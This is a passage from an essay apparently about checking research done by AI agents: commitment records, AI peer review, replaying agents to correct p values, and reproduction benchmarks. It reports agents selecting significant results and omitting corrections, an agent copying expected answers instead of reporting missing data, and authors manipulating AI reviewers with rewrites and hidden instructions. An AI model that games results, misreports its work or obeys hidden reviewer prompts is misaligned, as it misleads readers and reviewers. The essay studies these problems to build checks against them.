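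Storage is less of a problem. Fujimura's release, for example, gives instructions and checksums for outside datasets instead of copying them. But old records also have to remain checkable. PRML's developer has budgeted $3,000 to make sure a receipt from 2026 still works offline in 2036, after the original services and signing keys have changed.

Storing commitment records is easier than finding time to review them. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) logged 147 amendments to its plan, each with a record of how the researchers verified it. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need almost five hours. When an amendment affects a hypothesis, the paper helps by disclosing it at the point where it matters. Software could also list amendments written after the results first, so that a reviewer with half an hour would read the riskiest ones.

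### Can AI reviewers read the packages?

An AI model could read all 147 amendments in a few minutes, and many reviewers already rely on AI. Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 (21% of the total) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR allows reviewers to use language models but requires them to disclose this and holds them responsible for the result.

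Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used Pangram's labels to compare human and AI reviews of the same 8,015 papers. If someone picks one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the average human score ranks the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. These figures measure agreement with the conference's decisions, which are noisy, and the people making those decisions may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written.

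AI reviewers also tend to agree with each other. In a separate test on 60 papers, AI scores correlated at 0.49 with other AI scores but only 0.15 with human scores. A second AI review therefore adds less independent information than a second human review would.

Baumann and colleagues also showed how easily authors can raise an AI reviewer's score. They gave a language model the text of each of the 60 papers along with an AI review of it, and asked for a rewrite without running any new experiments. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, the rewritten papers scored an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Most changes were to style, and the more substantial ones were mostly interpretations that the results didn't support. The models in this test are no longer the best available, and this kind of rewriting may work less well on newer ones.

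AI reviews can still be useful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which AAAI, another large AI conference, provided an AI review alongside the human reviews. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical errors of their own.

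These experiments tested reviews of papers alone, not of complete packages. The automated reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for The AI Scientist combines five reviews of the paper's PDF, and all five would miss the other 39 settings. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that produces research papers in large numbers, notes that current automated reviewers aren't designed to catch invented results. The system's developers recruited human experts and audited each paper's source files.

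Zhang and colleagues gave AI reviewers read-only access to the source files. In its own inspection, the team found that 77% of Kimi Code's papers disagreed with their files, compared with 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's. Yet Kimi Code's average score was only 0.86 points lower than with a reviewer that saw just the papers, almost the same drop as Claude Code's. The drop in overall score therefore didn't reliably show how often a system's papers disagreed with their files. A list of specific mismatches would be more useful to an editor.

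AI reviewers are therefore better suited to narrow questions about a package, such as whether every planned control appears in the paper. Their answers should cite the relevant lines in the plan and the results so that a person can check them in a minute. The critical finding in Fujimura's run 018 was of this kind.

Packages would also give dishonest authors more ways to manipulate AI reviewers. Some scientists have already put invisible instructions in papers to get favourable AI reviews, which most conferences forbid. A trace of several million words has far more room for such instructions, and an agent could keep rewording its reasons for a deviation until an AI reviewer accepted them. Wording doesn't affect a program that compares hashes, dates and run counts, so conferences should run those checks without a language model.

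Confidentiality limits which AI tools reviewers can use. *AI in Peer Review*, by Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues, reports that most publishers forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to AI services, and recommends that journals run models on their own computers. RegCheck can already work this way. Bans are hard to enforce. ICML 2026 put hidden watermarks in its PDFs and found that about 1% of reviews broke a no-AI rule that the reviewers had agreed to. It rejected 497 papers as a result.

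Conferences could test whether packages help before asking everyone for them. NeurIPS designed a trial for 2026 in which reviewers work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help, and area chairs judge the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. A similar trial could plant a few known faults in submissions, such as an undisclosed search through 40 settings, give some reviewers the paper alone and others the paper with its package, and count how many faults each group finds.

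## What can a replicator do when the researcher is a program?

Reviewers work with the evidence that authors send them, but a replicator can collect more. If an AI agent did the research, a replicator can also run the agent again. Suppose an agent has found a significant association in a survey and written a paper about it. A replicator can check the paper in three ways.

| Check | What the replicator does | What it can expose | What it leaves open |
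|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Runs the final script on the same data | Miscopied or invented numbers, missing files | Whether the agent picked the result from many |
| Test the claim on new data | Runs the same analysis on people the agent never saw | Results that arose by chance | Whether the analysis measures the right thing |
| Rerun the agent | Gives the agent its original prompt and a different sample of the data | Whether its choice of analysis depends on the results | Whether the analysis measures the right thing |

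The last check is impractical with people, because a research team can't forget what it saw in the data and nobody would hire 1,000 teams to analyse one survey. An agent remembers nothing from its last session unless the harness supplies a record of it, so a replicator can restart it from scratch as often as the budget allows.

### Replaying an agent on smaller samples

Gunsilius and colleagues developed a statistical test that measures how often an agent repeats the same choice. The test doesn't require anyone to understand how the agent searches. Their four agents reported significant findings in many datasets that contained no effects, from 54% of them for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna.

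1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p value and leaves a script that computes it.
2. The replicator draws many random subsamples, often a tenth of the data each, and runs that script on every one.
3. A subsample counts as favourable if the script's p value is at or below the one the agent reported, and as unfavourable otherwise.
4. Fresh copies of the agent receive the original prompt and one subsample each, some favourable and some not.
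5. Each copy commits to an analysis. Only then does it read a description of the original and state whether the two match.

If the copies choose the original analysis equally often in both groups, the agent's choice didn't depend on the result. If they choose it more often on favourable subsamples, the reported p value is too small.

The subsamples have to be much smaller than the full dataset, because large ones would share whatever feature of the full data led the agent to its analysis. The subsamples also have to look genuine. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the file and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two, so the team began to update the codebook as well.

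### Correcting the p value

If researchers fix an analysis in advance and there is no effect, its p value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that it is at most some number u is therefore u. But a reader of the agent's paper needs the chance of a p value that low *given that the agent chose this analysis*. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(p ≤ u | chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(chosen | p ≤ u) / P(chosen)

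The first term on the right is u. The remaining fraction is the selection multiplier, λ, which is how often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks at least this favourable, divided by how often the agent chooses it overall. The corrected p value is the reported one times λ. For example, a reported p value of 0.03 and a multiplier of 2.42 give a corrected value of 0.03 × 2.42 ≈ 0.07, which no longer passes the 0.05 threshold.

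The multiplier of 2.42 comes from a real test, though with a smaller p value. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna survey data from 46 countries and an imaginary pro-immigration think tank's request for the "most compelling finding". The agent ran the same regression on six measures of support for welfare and picked the one with the clearest estimate. It reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower where there were more immigrants (p = 0.0123), presumably the opposite of what the think tank would want.

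The team then replayed the agent 1,000 times on subsamples of 16 countries. It chose the original analysis in 79 of 500 favourable cases (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). When there is no effect, favourable cases make up 1.23% of the total, so the overall rate is 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4%, or about 6.5%. Dividing 15.8% by this rate gives the multiplier of 2.42, and the corrected p value is 0.030, which is still significant.

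The same formula works for setting 17. An agent that always reports the smallest of 40 p values, all from useless settings, will pick setting 17 on one night in 40 (2.5%). On nights when setting 17 has a p value of 0.02 or less, the agent will pick it 69% of the time. The multiplier is about 28 and the corrected p value is 0.55, the same as the chance that the smallest of 40 p values is 0.02 or less. A replicator could estimate this correction from replays without knowing that the agent had tried 40 settings.

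### How well the correction works

The team tested the correction on simulated trials of an employment programme and on data from three published economics studies. In the economics data, they shuffled the real treatment or invented one, so that any effect an agent found was false.

| Data | Agent's own p value is significant | Significant after replay | Same analysis is significant on new data |
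|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% to 5.9% |
| Three real studies, false treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | Not reported |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 67.9% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 98.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false findings. The 5.1% rate comes from 5 of 99 datasets, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%, which is still far below 98%.

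Replay also discarded many true findings. With the smaller effect, half the results survived replay, while a test of employment fixed in advance would have detected the effect 79% of the time. Running the agent's analysis on a fresh dataset of the same size also did better than replay. Replay is therefore most useful when nobody can collect new data, as with a survey of past decades.

The correction depends on several conditions:

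- The agent's code is correct, and the agent describes its analysis accurately.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries. The method doesn't cover time series or maps, where neighbouring observations are related.
- The user wrote the prompt before seeing any results. If a person disliked the first answer and asked for another, replaying the final prompt would miss that choice.
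- The agent selects on a small subsample at least about as strongly as on the full data.
- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough to count.

Open-ended prompts often violate the last condition. For 19 of the 99 datasets from simulated trials without effects, none of the 640 replays used the original analysis. The method then gives no estimate and treats the finding as not significant. In a real study, some findings treated this way could be true, but replay can't show which.

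More replays don't always give a clear answer either. The team gave GPT-6-Luna data from a classic study by David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The agent reported that employment had risen (p = 0.025). After about 3,000 replays, the corrected p value was 0.043, but the upper end of its confidence range was 0.052, above the usual 0.05 cutoff, so the test could not confirm the finding.

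### Why the agent's own count isn't enough

An agent can try to correct for its own search. On the same restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which raised its p value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replay gave a p value of 0.053.

The two numbers differ so much because the agent's correction treats every test as an equal candidate for the headline result. The count is also unreliable. When the team replayed the agent on subsamples, the count ranged from 6 to 194 tests, because what the agent saw early on affected how many more it ran. A valid correction would have to include analyses that the agent would have run had the data looked different, and even a complete log of a single session doesn't contain those.

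Agents also tended to leave the correction out of their main finding. In the simulated trials without effects, GPT-6.1-Sol and both Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, but they never returned the corrected p value as the main finding.

### The m-value

A replicator can also keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. Miao and colleagues, who ran the experiment with opposing personas, propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have done. For a reported result t, they define

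m = 2 × min(share of analyses with results ≤ t, share with results ≥ t)

If 2% of reasonable analyses give a result at or below the reported one, m is 0.04. Doubling the 2% accounts for results that are unusual in either direction, as in a two-sided p value.

Researchers rarely record every analysis they consider, so the team uses agents to produce the comparison set, a procedure it calls Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, 60 agents with favourable, hostile or neutral personas each tried about 100 analyses. A reviewing model removed the analyses with serious errors, leaving 4,392 of roughly 6,000. The set cost about $100, and anyone can compare it with any number of published claims on the same question.

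The middle 95% of these analyses had Z statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same survey could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Miao and colleagues then compared 897 analyses by human teams with this set. If the human results had been typical, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% overall and 40% among the statistically significant results.

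They interpret this excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting. Part of it may reflect different methods, since about a fifth of the human analyses used model types the agents never tried. An unusual analysis can also be the best one if most of the others share a mistake.

| Measure | What stays fixed | What varies | What a small value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p value | The analysis | The data | The data would be surprising if there were no effect |
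| Corrected p value | The agent and its prompt | The data, and so the agent's choice | The result would be surprising even after allowing for the agent's choice |
| m-value | The data | The analysis | Few reasonable analyses give such an extreme result |

The measures can give conflicting results. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for the finding about support for the unemployed, so it was an ordinary result among the agents' analyses. But replay showed that the agent favoured the finding when it was significant.

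They also object that the m-value depends on who is in the comparison set. Adding agents with extreme anti-immigration personas would make an extreme anti-immigration result look normal, even though the result and the data stayed the same. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared set. They rebuilt their set with a different company's agent and got the same verdict on 93% of the human results, which suggests that the choice of agent mattered less than the choice of personas might.

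### How well agents reproduce published work

Both methods assume that the reported analysis runs. Agents have become good at checking this. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* introduces SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 papers. An agent receives the data and code, with the authors' names removed, and has to reproduce a particular published result. The study also tested agents on the social science part of CORE-Bench, an older benchmark. A paper counts as reproduced only if the agent gets every task from it right.

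| Test | Claude Code, tasks | Claude Code, papers | Codex, tasks | Codex, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci-Repro-Bench, data and code | 93.4% | 78.0% | 62.1% | 35.8% |
| SocSci-Repro-Bench, with the published paper too | 94.5% | 80.4% | 65.4% | 41.4% |
| CORE-Bench, names visible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench, names removed | 88.9% | 81.0% | 76.5% | 69.0% |

These scores measure the agents, not the reliability of social science. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, the researchers kept only results they had already reproduced by hand three times. Alizadeh and colleagues note that CORE-Bench has a similar bias because its 90 papers come from a service that stores code in ready-to-run packages.

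The perfect scores with names visible may mean that agents recognised some papers and recalled or inferred the answers. Recognition may not explain the whole drop, though. Without the names, Codex failed to produce any answer for 16.7% of the tasks, up from none, so removing them may have made some packages harder to run.

Giving an agent the published paper helped it slightly on ordinary tasks but made it worse at recognizing impossible ones. On the ten impossible tasks, where the right answer was that the data or code was missing, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%. It often copied the expected number from the paper instead. A replicator should therefore withhold the published results until the agent has produced its own.

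Progress has been fast. On the hardest level of the full CORE-Bench, the best agent scored 19% in 2024, and a later one using Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%. PaperBench is harder because agents must write the experimental code for machine-learning papers themselves. In an early test, the best agent scored 27% and human experts scored 41%. All these models are now old, including the Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex used for the scores in the table, so current agents probably do better.

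### Judging reproducibility without running anything

It takes less work to have a model read the paper and judge whether someone could reproduce it. In *ARA*, Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) describe Agentic Reproducibility Assessment, a system that turns a paper into a diagram of its data, methods, experiments and results, then grades from 1 to 4 how well the text describes each part. The team reports about 61% accuracy against human judgements on three collections of papers.

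The 61% figure can't be the share of exact matches on all three collections. One of them, REPRO-Bench, contains 112 social science papers and, according to *PaperRepro* (2026), also grades them from 1 to 4. The system's grades differed from the human ones by 1.19 on average. If 61% had matched exactly, the other 39% would have had to differ by slightly more than three grades on average, but the largest possible difference on this scale is three.

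The 61% may instead be an average over four yes-or-no questions, one for each grade. Exact agreement would then be about 21%, no better than guessing. The diagram might still help a reviewer notice a missing setting or dataset, but the scores are weak evidence that a paper will reproduce.

### What a successful reproduction leaves untested

In the persona experiment, scripts from opposing agents could both reproduce perfectly and still support opposite conclusions.

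Large studies of human research show that a result can reproduce when the code is rerun and still change under a different analysis. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, checked 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the claims reproduced. When the team tried other reasonable analyses of the same data, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

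SCORE, which replicated 55% of claims in the social and behavioural sciences, mostly ran a harder test by collecting independent evidence. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that its replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects, so small samples don't explain most of the failures. Because the two projects studied different papers, the drop from 85% to 72% to 55% is only a rough guide to how much each check adds.

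The replicator's experience also affects the result of a check. Brodeur and colleagues report that more experienced research teams found lower robustness. A replicator who hands the work to an agent should expect the choice of agent to matter in the same way.

### When the model is gone

If a company withdraws the model that did the research, nobody can replay the agent, and a replay with a different model shows only how that model behaves. On the restaurant data, the multiplier was 1.72 for GPT-6-Luna and 1.98 for GPT-6.1-Sol, but almost exactly 1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not lead with the most striking of about 30 results. A replicator who used Claude in place of a retired GPT model would have found no selection and left the original p value uncorrected.

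Gunsilius and colleagues were able to repeat the persona experiment with the original model, Sonnet 4.6, which was still available. They used a corrected version of the data and again found opposing results. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. When they then tried Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

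Without Sonnet 4.6, the replication could not have shown whether the first study was wrong or the models had changed. The result also weakens the m-value's method of building a comparison set, since personas that agents ignore won't push them towards less obvious analyses. But newer agents still select for significant results. GPT-6-Luna, which ignored its persona, found something significant in 97 of 99 datasets without effects.

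Authors can reduce the problem by running the replays before they publish, while the model is still available, and releasing the logs. Using an open-weight model avoids the problem altogether.

### Changing tools and random variation

Old code often breaks because the software around it has changed. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Codex had trouble with missing packages, file paths that existed only on the author's computer, and functions that newer software no longer supports. It produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks. Claude Code repaired every package without help. This saves labour, but a replicator should compare the repaired code with the original, since a repair can also change the analysis.

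An agent may also act differently on a second run even when nothing has changed. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran GPT-6-Luna 20 times on the full immigration data, it led with the original finding 13 times. A single rerun with a different finding is therefore not a failed replication. The replicator has to run the agent many times and report how often each result appears.

### Who pays for replications, and who publishes them?

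The cost of replaying an agent's work depends mostly on what the agent does between reading the prompt and choosing a result. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 1,000 replays of a survey analysis would cost about $1,700. That is little for a finding that might influence policy, but nearly 200 times the $9 that Zhang and colleagues paid per AI-written paper in their tests.

Replay is not worth the compute for setting 17. Each replay would repeat a night of 400 training runs, so even 240 replays would need 96,000 runs. Testing the setting directly with new seeds takes 40 runs.

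Replicating research by humans has required large grants and a lot of labour. Saunders writes in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)* that SCORE took seven years, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its researchers analysed nearly 3,900 articles but attempted new replications for only 164, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026).

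The Institute for Replication, where Brodeur works, is trying to make such checks routine. Its discussion paper series includes *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), a forerunner of the study of 110 articles. The *Nature* version describes an ongoing effort to reproduce studies in large numbers and to expand into other disciplines.

Computational researchers can also publish in *ReScience C*, a journal devoted to replications, whose reviewers check that the new code works. Riehl and colleagues counted 213 articles there since 2015, or about 20 a year.

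## Would requiring these records improve research?

Replications cost money, and so does producing and reading plans and logs. The large machine-learning conferences don't yet require plans or logs, so most of the evidence on whether requiring them would help comes from research done by people.

### Heart trials before and after the registry

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute and each costing more than $500,000 a year. They compared the trials published before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, with the later ones.

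| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Kaplan and Irvin think registration contributed to the fall, because researchers who had named their main outcome could no longer pick the best of several afterwards. Their most direct evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If those researchers had been free to present that measure as their main outcome, the results might have looked much as they did before 2000.

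But the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, since all the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed, so Kaplan and Irvin rule out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with effective treatments instead. They also note that approvals of new cardiovascular drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later drugs may have been worse.

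Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before the registry opened, so their researchers registered them partway through. Registration could still have limited what the researchers reported, but it couldn't have shaped their original plans.

A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the fall. About half the earlier trials used outcomes such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the later ones. Among trials whose main outcome was death or a clinical event such as a heart attack, the number showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

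Studies in psychology point the same way. Vaccaro cites several, including a comparison of Registered Reports with ordinary papers by Scheel and colleagues (2021), as early evidence that planning in advance leads to smaller effects and more null results. This may be because researchers search less for a significant result, journals publish more of the failures, or researchers choose the format for riskier ideas. The first two are benefits of the reform, but the third isn't, and researchers can't distinguish them simply by comparing published papers. An experiment that assigned the requirement at random could distinguish them, and it would be much easier to run with copies of an agent than with human teams.

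### Undisclosed deviations

Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the first papers, from 2015 to 2017, to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They found 38 plans but had to set 11 aside, either because they couldn't tell which version was final or because the plan lacked basics such as a statistical analysis.

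They compared the other 27 plans with the published studies on six points, including the sample size and the analysis. Two studies had no deviations and one disclosed all its deviations. The remaining 24 (89%) had at least one deviation that the authors didn't fully disclose, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12).

The 89% is not a rate of p-hacking, because some deviations were trivial, and leaving out a planned exclusion rule counted as a deviation even if the rule turned out to be irrelevant. But Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague. A smaller check, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, found that four papers, 28% of its sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

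Reviewers rarely look at preregistered plans. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals. Only 14% of the articles had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration.

Authors also have a reason not to report deviations from their plans. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of researchers who had never preregistered worried that deviating from a plan would damage a study's credibility. Among those who had, 17% said they had experienced this problem.

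Automatic lists of deviations, like LoopTitan's, could fix part of this. But if reviewers mark down a paper for 12 honestly reported deviations, authors will learn to write vaguer plans.

### Hullman's case against using plans as a filter

Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, is more worried about what happens when reviewers do act on such records. She starts by distinguishing two uses of automated checks.

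- **Integrity filtering** asks whether a paper is what it claims to be. Do the numbers follow from the data and code, and do the cited papers exist? A paper that fails has a serious problem, but passing says little about its scientific value.
- **Epistemic filtering** uses features that software can detect, such as a preregistration or a result that survives many variations, to rank or reject papers by their scientific worth.

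Hullman examined 23 recent papers that connect detectable signals with research quality. She argues that researchers in this literature show that a model can detect a signal, then assume that the signal identifies good science. She considers three signals in detail.

Preregistration is the closest analogue to a commitment record. Hullman argues that a result can be valid even when the researcher used the same data to choose an analysis and to test it, if the calculation accounts for how the researcher chose the analysis. A correction for multiple tests can sometimes do this without a prior plan, and the replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues is another attempt to do so. A strict preregistration requirement would also favour questions that are easy to specify in advance. Much of the progress in machine learning has come from building benchmarks and studying errors, which rarely start with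 a precise hypothesis.

If a robustness check finds that 70% of alternative analyses support a claim, that doesn't give the claim a 70% chance of being true, because the analyses aren't a random sample from a well-defined population. Experts disagree about which analyses to include, and some analyses may answer a different question.

Replication can appear to confirm a false improvement or miss a real one. A model exposed to the test answers will outperform other models whenever someone repeats the comparison. A real improvement may fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small to detect it.

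Hullman's last step concerns incentives. Economists have shown that when an employer can measure only part of a job, workers shift their effort to that part. Authors would likewise put more work into robustness tables and less into better theories or measurements. Hullman suggests a robustness filter might have discouraged early work on language models, whose gains varied a lot from one test to another. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) makes the similar but more optimistic prediction that authors will use AI to build robustness tests into their projects from the start, because that will be the best way to pass automated review.

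### When does a signal help a reviewer?

Hullman doesn't want to ban AI from peer review. She asks developers to state which decision a signal should inform and under what assumptions it helps. Decision theory offers a way to measure this:

value of a signal = V_S − V_0

V_0 is how well a reviewer can expect to do by making the same decision about every paper. V_S is how well the reviewer can expect to do by making the best decision after seeing the signal. If the signal would never change the decision, its value is zero.

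Hullman applies this to a statistical model fitted to the 100 psychology replications. In the model, only 21% of studies have an effect large enough, relative to the noise, to give 80% power. A reviewer who has to pass those studies and flag the others would be right 79% of the time by flagging everything. Knowing whether each result was significant and whether it replicated would make the reviewer more accurate.

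But 78% of the studies get the direction of the effect right. Neither signal helps a reviewer who cares only about direction, because whatever the signal shows, the direction is still more likely to be right than wrong, and the best decision is always to pass the study.

### Informing a reviewer without deciding acceptance

A conference can ask for commitment records without using them to choose papers. If the authors made no plan, a reviewer can still recommend the paper and ask them to call the result exploratory. In Fujimura's run 018, a rule written in advance helped the reviewer correct an overstated claim, which improved the paper.

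Hullman expects this reply and isn't satisfied by it. People rely too heavily on what software shows them, especially when they lack the time or knowledge to check it. Reviewers also lose time on the flags they reject. And if a tool's developers can't say what a flag means for the decision, the average reviewer is unlikely to work it out.

The reply succeeds for one narrow use. When a paper presents a result as a planned test, a dated record can show whether the plan came first, which is a question of integrity. The date can't show whether planned studies deserve a higher score than unplanned ones, which is an epistemic question. Under Hullman's minimum standard, developers fill in a short specification for each signal. The specification for a commitment record could look like this.

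| Component | Commitment record |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer wants to know | Whether the reported p value has its ordinary meaning |
| Signal | A plan dated before the runs, with a count of all plans and runs |
| Decision | Accept the result as confirmatory, or ask the authors to label it exploratory |
| Assumptions | The count is complete, and neither the authors nor their agents had seen the results |
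| Failure cases | Hidden plans, or a careful test of the wrong thing |
| Likely misreading | Treating a plan as evidence that the finding is important or true |
| Likely response from authors | Registering safe, trivial hypotheses |

Robustness checks can serve reviewers in the same way. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) has AI agents test how much published results depend on the authors' choices, and proposes giving the findings to referees without a recommendation to accept or reject. Ten assessments cost a median of $56 and took about three hours of agent time each. A journal could pay for these checks itself instead of asking authors to do so.

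### Why 50 robustness checks might become 7,000

Economists usually support a result by repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices, such as a different sample or different control variables. These robustness checks were persuasive partly because they took work. In a 2026 working paper, Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculate what happens when the checks take almost no work. Their calculation, which dyb summarises in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, rests on several assumptions.

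- The journal announces its rule for accepting papers in advance and sticks to it.
- The researcher pays a fixed cost for each test, stops when another test isn't worth the cost, and reports only the favourable results. The editor can't see what is missing.
- The tests in a paper overlap a little, so 100 tests contain about as much information as 85 independent ones.
- Papers fall into three groups: 62% with no effect, 31% with a moderate effect and 8% with a very large one. Every very large effect counts as true.

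Fishman and Sekeres estimated these proportions from about 100 economics papers. An AI pipeline took 14 minutes to reproduce a paper's main result, while the fastest human reanalysis in a replication project took 40 hours, so they treated testing as about 172 times faster. The typical paper reported 50 regressions. The journal would have to require 6,994 favourable checks to keep false findings at 5% of accepted papers after this increase in speed.

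The figure of 7,000 is a poor target because it depends on a single timing comparison and on papers from one economics association, and Fishman and Sekeres themselves present it as unworkable. It illustrates that the length of a robustness table stops being useful evidence when adding to the table takes almost no effort. A stricter significance threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers can search longer for a result that meets it.

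Sekeres explains the reasoning with a simpler model in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*. Suppose a journal asks for three favourable tests, and each test of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of coming out favourable. If the tests are independent, a researcher who runs only three has a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing. With 40 tests to choose from, the chance is 32%, and with 200 it is 99.8%. True hypotheses pass too, so when researchers can run enough tests, passing reveals almost nothing about whether a hypothesis is true.

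Random audits work better. The editor draws a few tests from a list that the researcher fixed before seeing any results. Suppose 10% of submitted hypotheses are true, and a test detects a true one 80% of the time. After one favourable audit, the chance that the hypothesis is true rises from 10% to 64%:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

After two favourable audits it reaches 97%. The number of tests the researcher ran privately no longer matters. But this also assumes the tests are independent, and Sekeres acknowledges that different analyses of the same data usually aren't.

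Audits also leave two ways to cheat. An author who writes the list of tests after seeing the results can fill it with tests that pass. An agent can also search through hypotheses instead of tests. If each false hypothesis has a 1% chance of surviving a complete audit, an agent that examines 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that survives. As with hidden plans, the editor would need to know how many the agent examined.

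Requiring a result to survive every check would be a mistake, because a journal that did so would reject nearly everything, including true findings. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to vary the analysis choices in 324 finance papers. Among claims that the agents could reproduce, and whose original analysis they could identify, average support was 81% with the original choices, 64% with one choice changed, and 47% with three or more changed. The paper concludes that no study is likely to hold up under every defensible analysis.

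### Registered Reports in AI research

The case for Registered Reports is stronger than their absence from AI research suggests. Several years ago, before today's research agents, Gundersen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology found that 18 of the top 20 AI journals encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered Registered Reports. He considered the usual reasons for this and rejected most of them. For example, AI research isn't mainly theoretical, since 81% of the papers he had surveyed from top conferences were experimental. Competition doesn't make the results more reliable either, because rival teams hurry to publish their most impressive findings.

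Gundersen accepted that the format doesn't suit theory or exploration. It also slows researchers down, which matters in a field where another team may publish the same idea first. Most conferences have one deadline and one round of review, so they can't review a plan and then wait for the results. He suggested that a conference with several rounds could review the plan in one and the paper in a later one, but worried about authors who didn't finish in time.

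Agents reduce that last problem because they can often finish the experiments within days, though the wait for reviewers remains. The format could still have helped with the retest of setting 17. Authors who knew a null result was publishable would have had less reason to open the draft with the exploratory p value of 0.02.

### Small groups and empty plans

Vaccaro accepts that detailed plans take work and can force researchers to report an analysis they later realise is poor. She thinks a literature full of hidden choices would harm the field more. But the burden on each group depends heavily on the experiment.

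For setting 17, the committed test adds 40 runs to the 400 the agent had already done, an increase of 10%. In the LoopTitan study of language models, one run took about 39 GPU hours. Forty runs would take about 1,560 GPU hours, roughly five times as much as the eight-run study of 3 November. A rule requiring 20 seeds per group would shut small laboratories out of that kind of research, but they could state how many seeds they used with almost no extra work.

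Reviewers' time is also limited. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models an editor who demands more material to separate strong researchers from weak ones. When drafting takes a lot of effort, only strong researchers find the demand worth meeting. As drafting gets easier, weak researchers can imitate them, so the editor has to ask for still more, and reviewers have to read it. A long evidence package is therefore not a sign of quality, and conferences would do better to ask for a short one in a fixed format that software can check.

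When plans take little effort to write, agents can also easily produce uninformative ones. An agent could register the prediction that a classifier with setting 17 will finish training and beat random guessing. It could specify the seeds, the statistical test and the stopping rule, and add a valid timestamp. The plan would pass every automated check, but it would not test whether setting 17 is better than the default.

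A person has to judge whether a test could have gone against the claim. Software can't easily do this, because the fault lies in the question. Authors can help by stating in advance which result would count against their claim and how likely they think it is. Their record over many plans also helps. About a third of Mullick and Tüzün's predictions failed, for example, so they can't all have been safe. If an agent's predictions never fail, a reviewer should look at what it chose to predict.

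### Loops that need to change course

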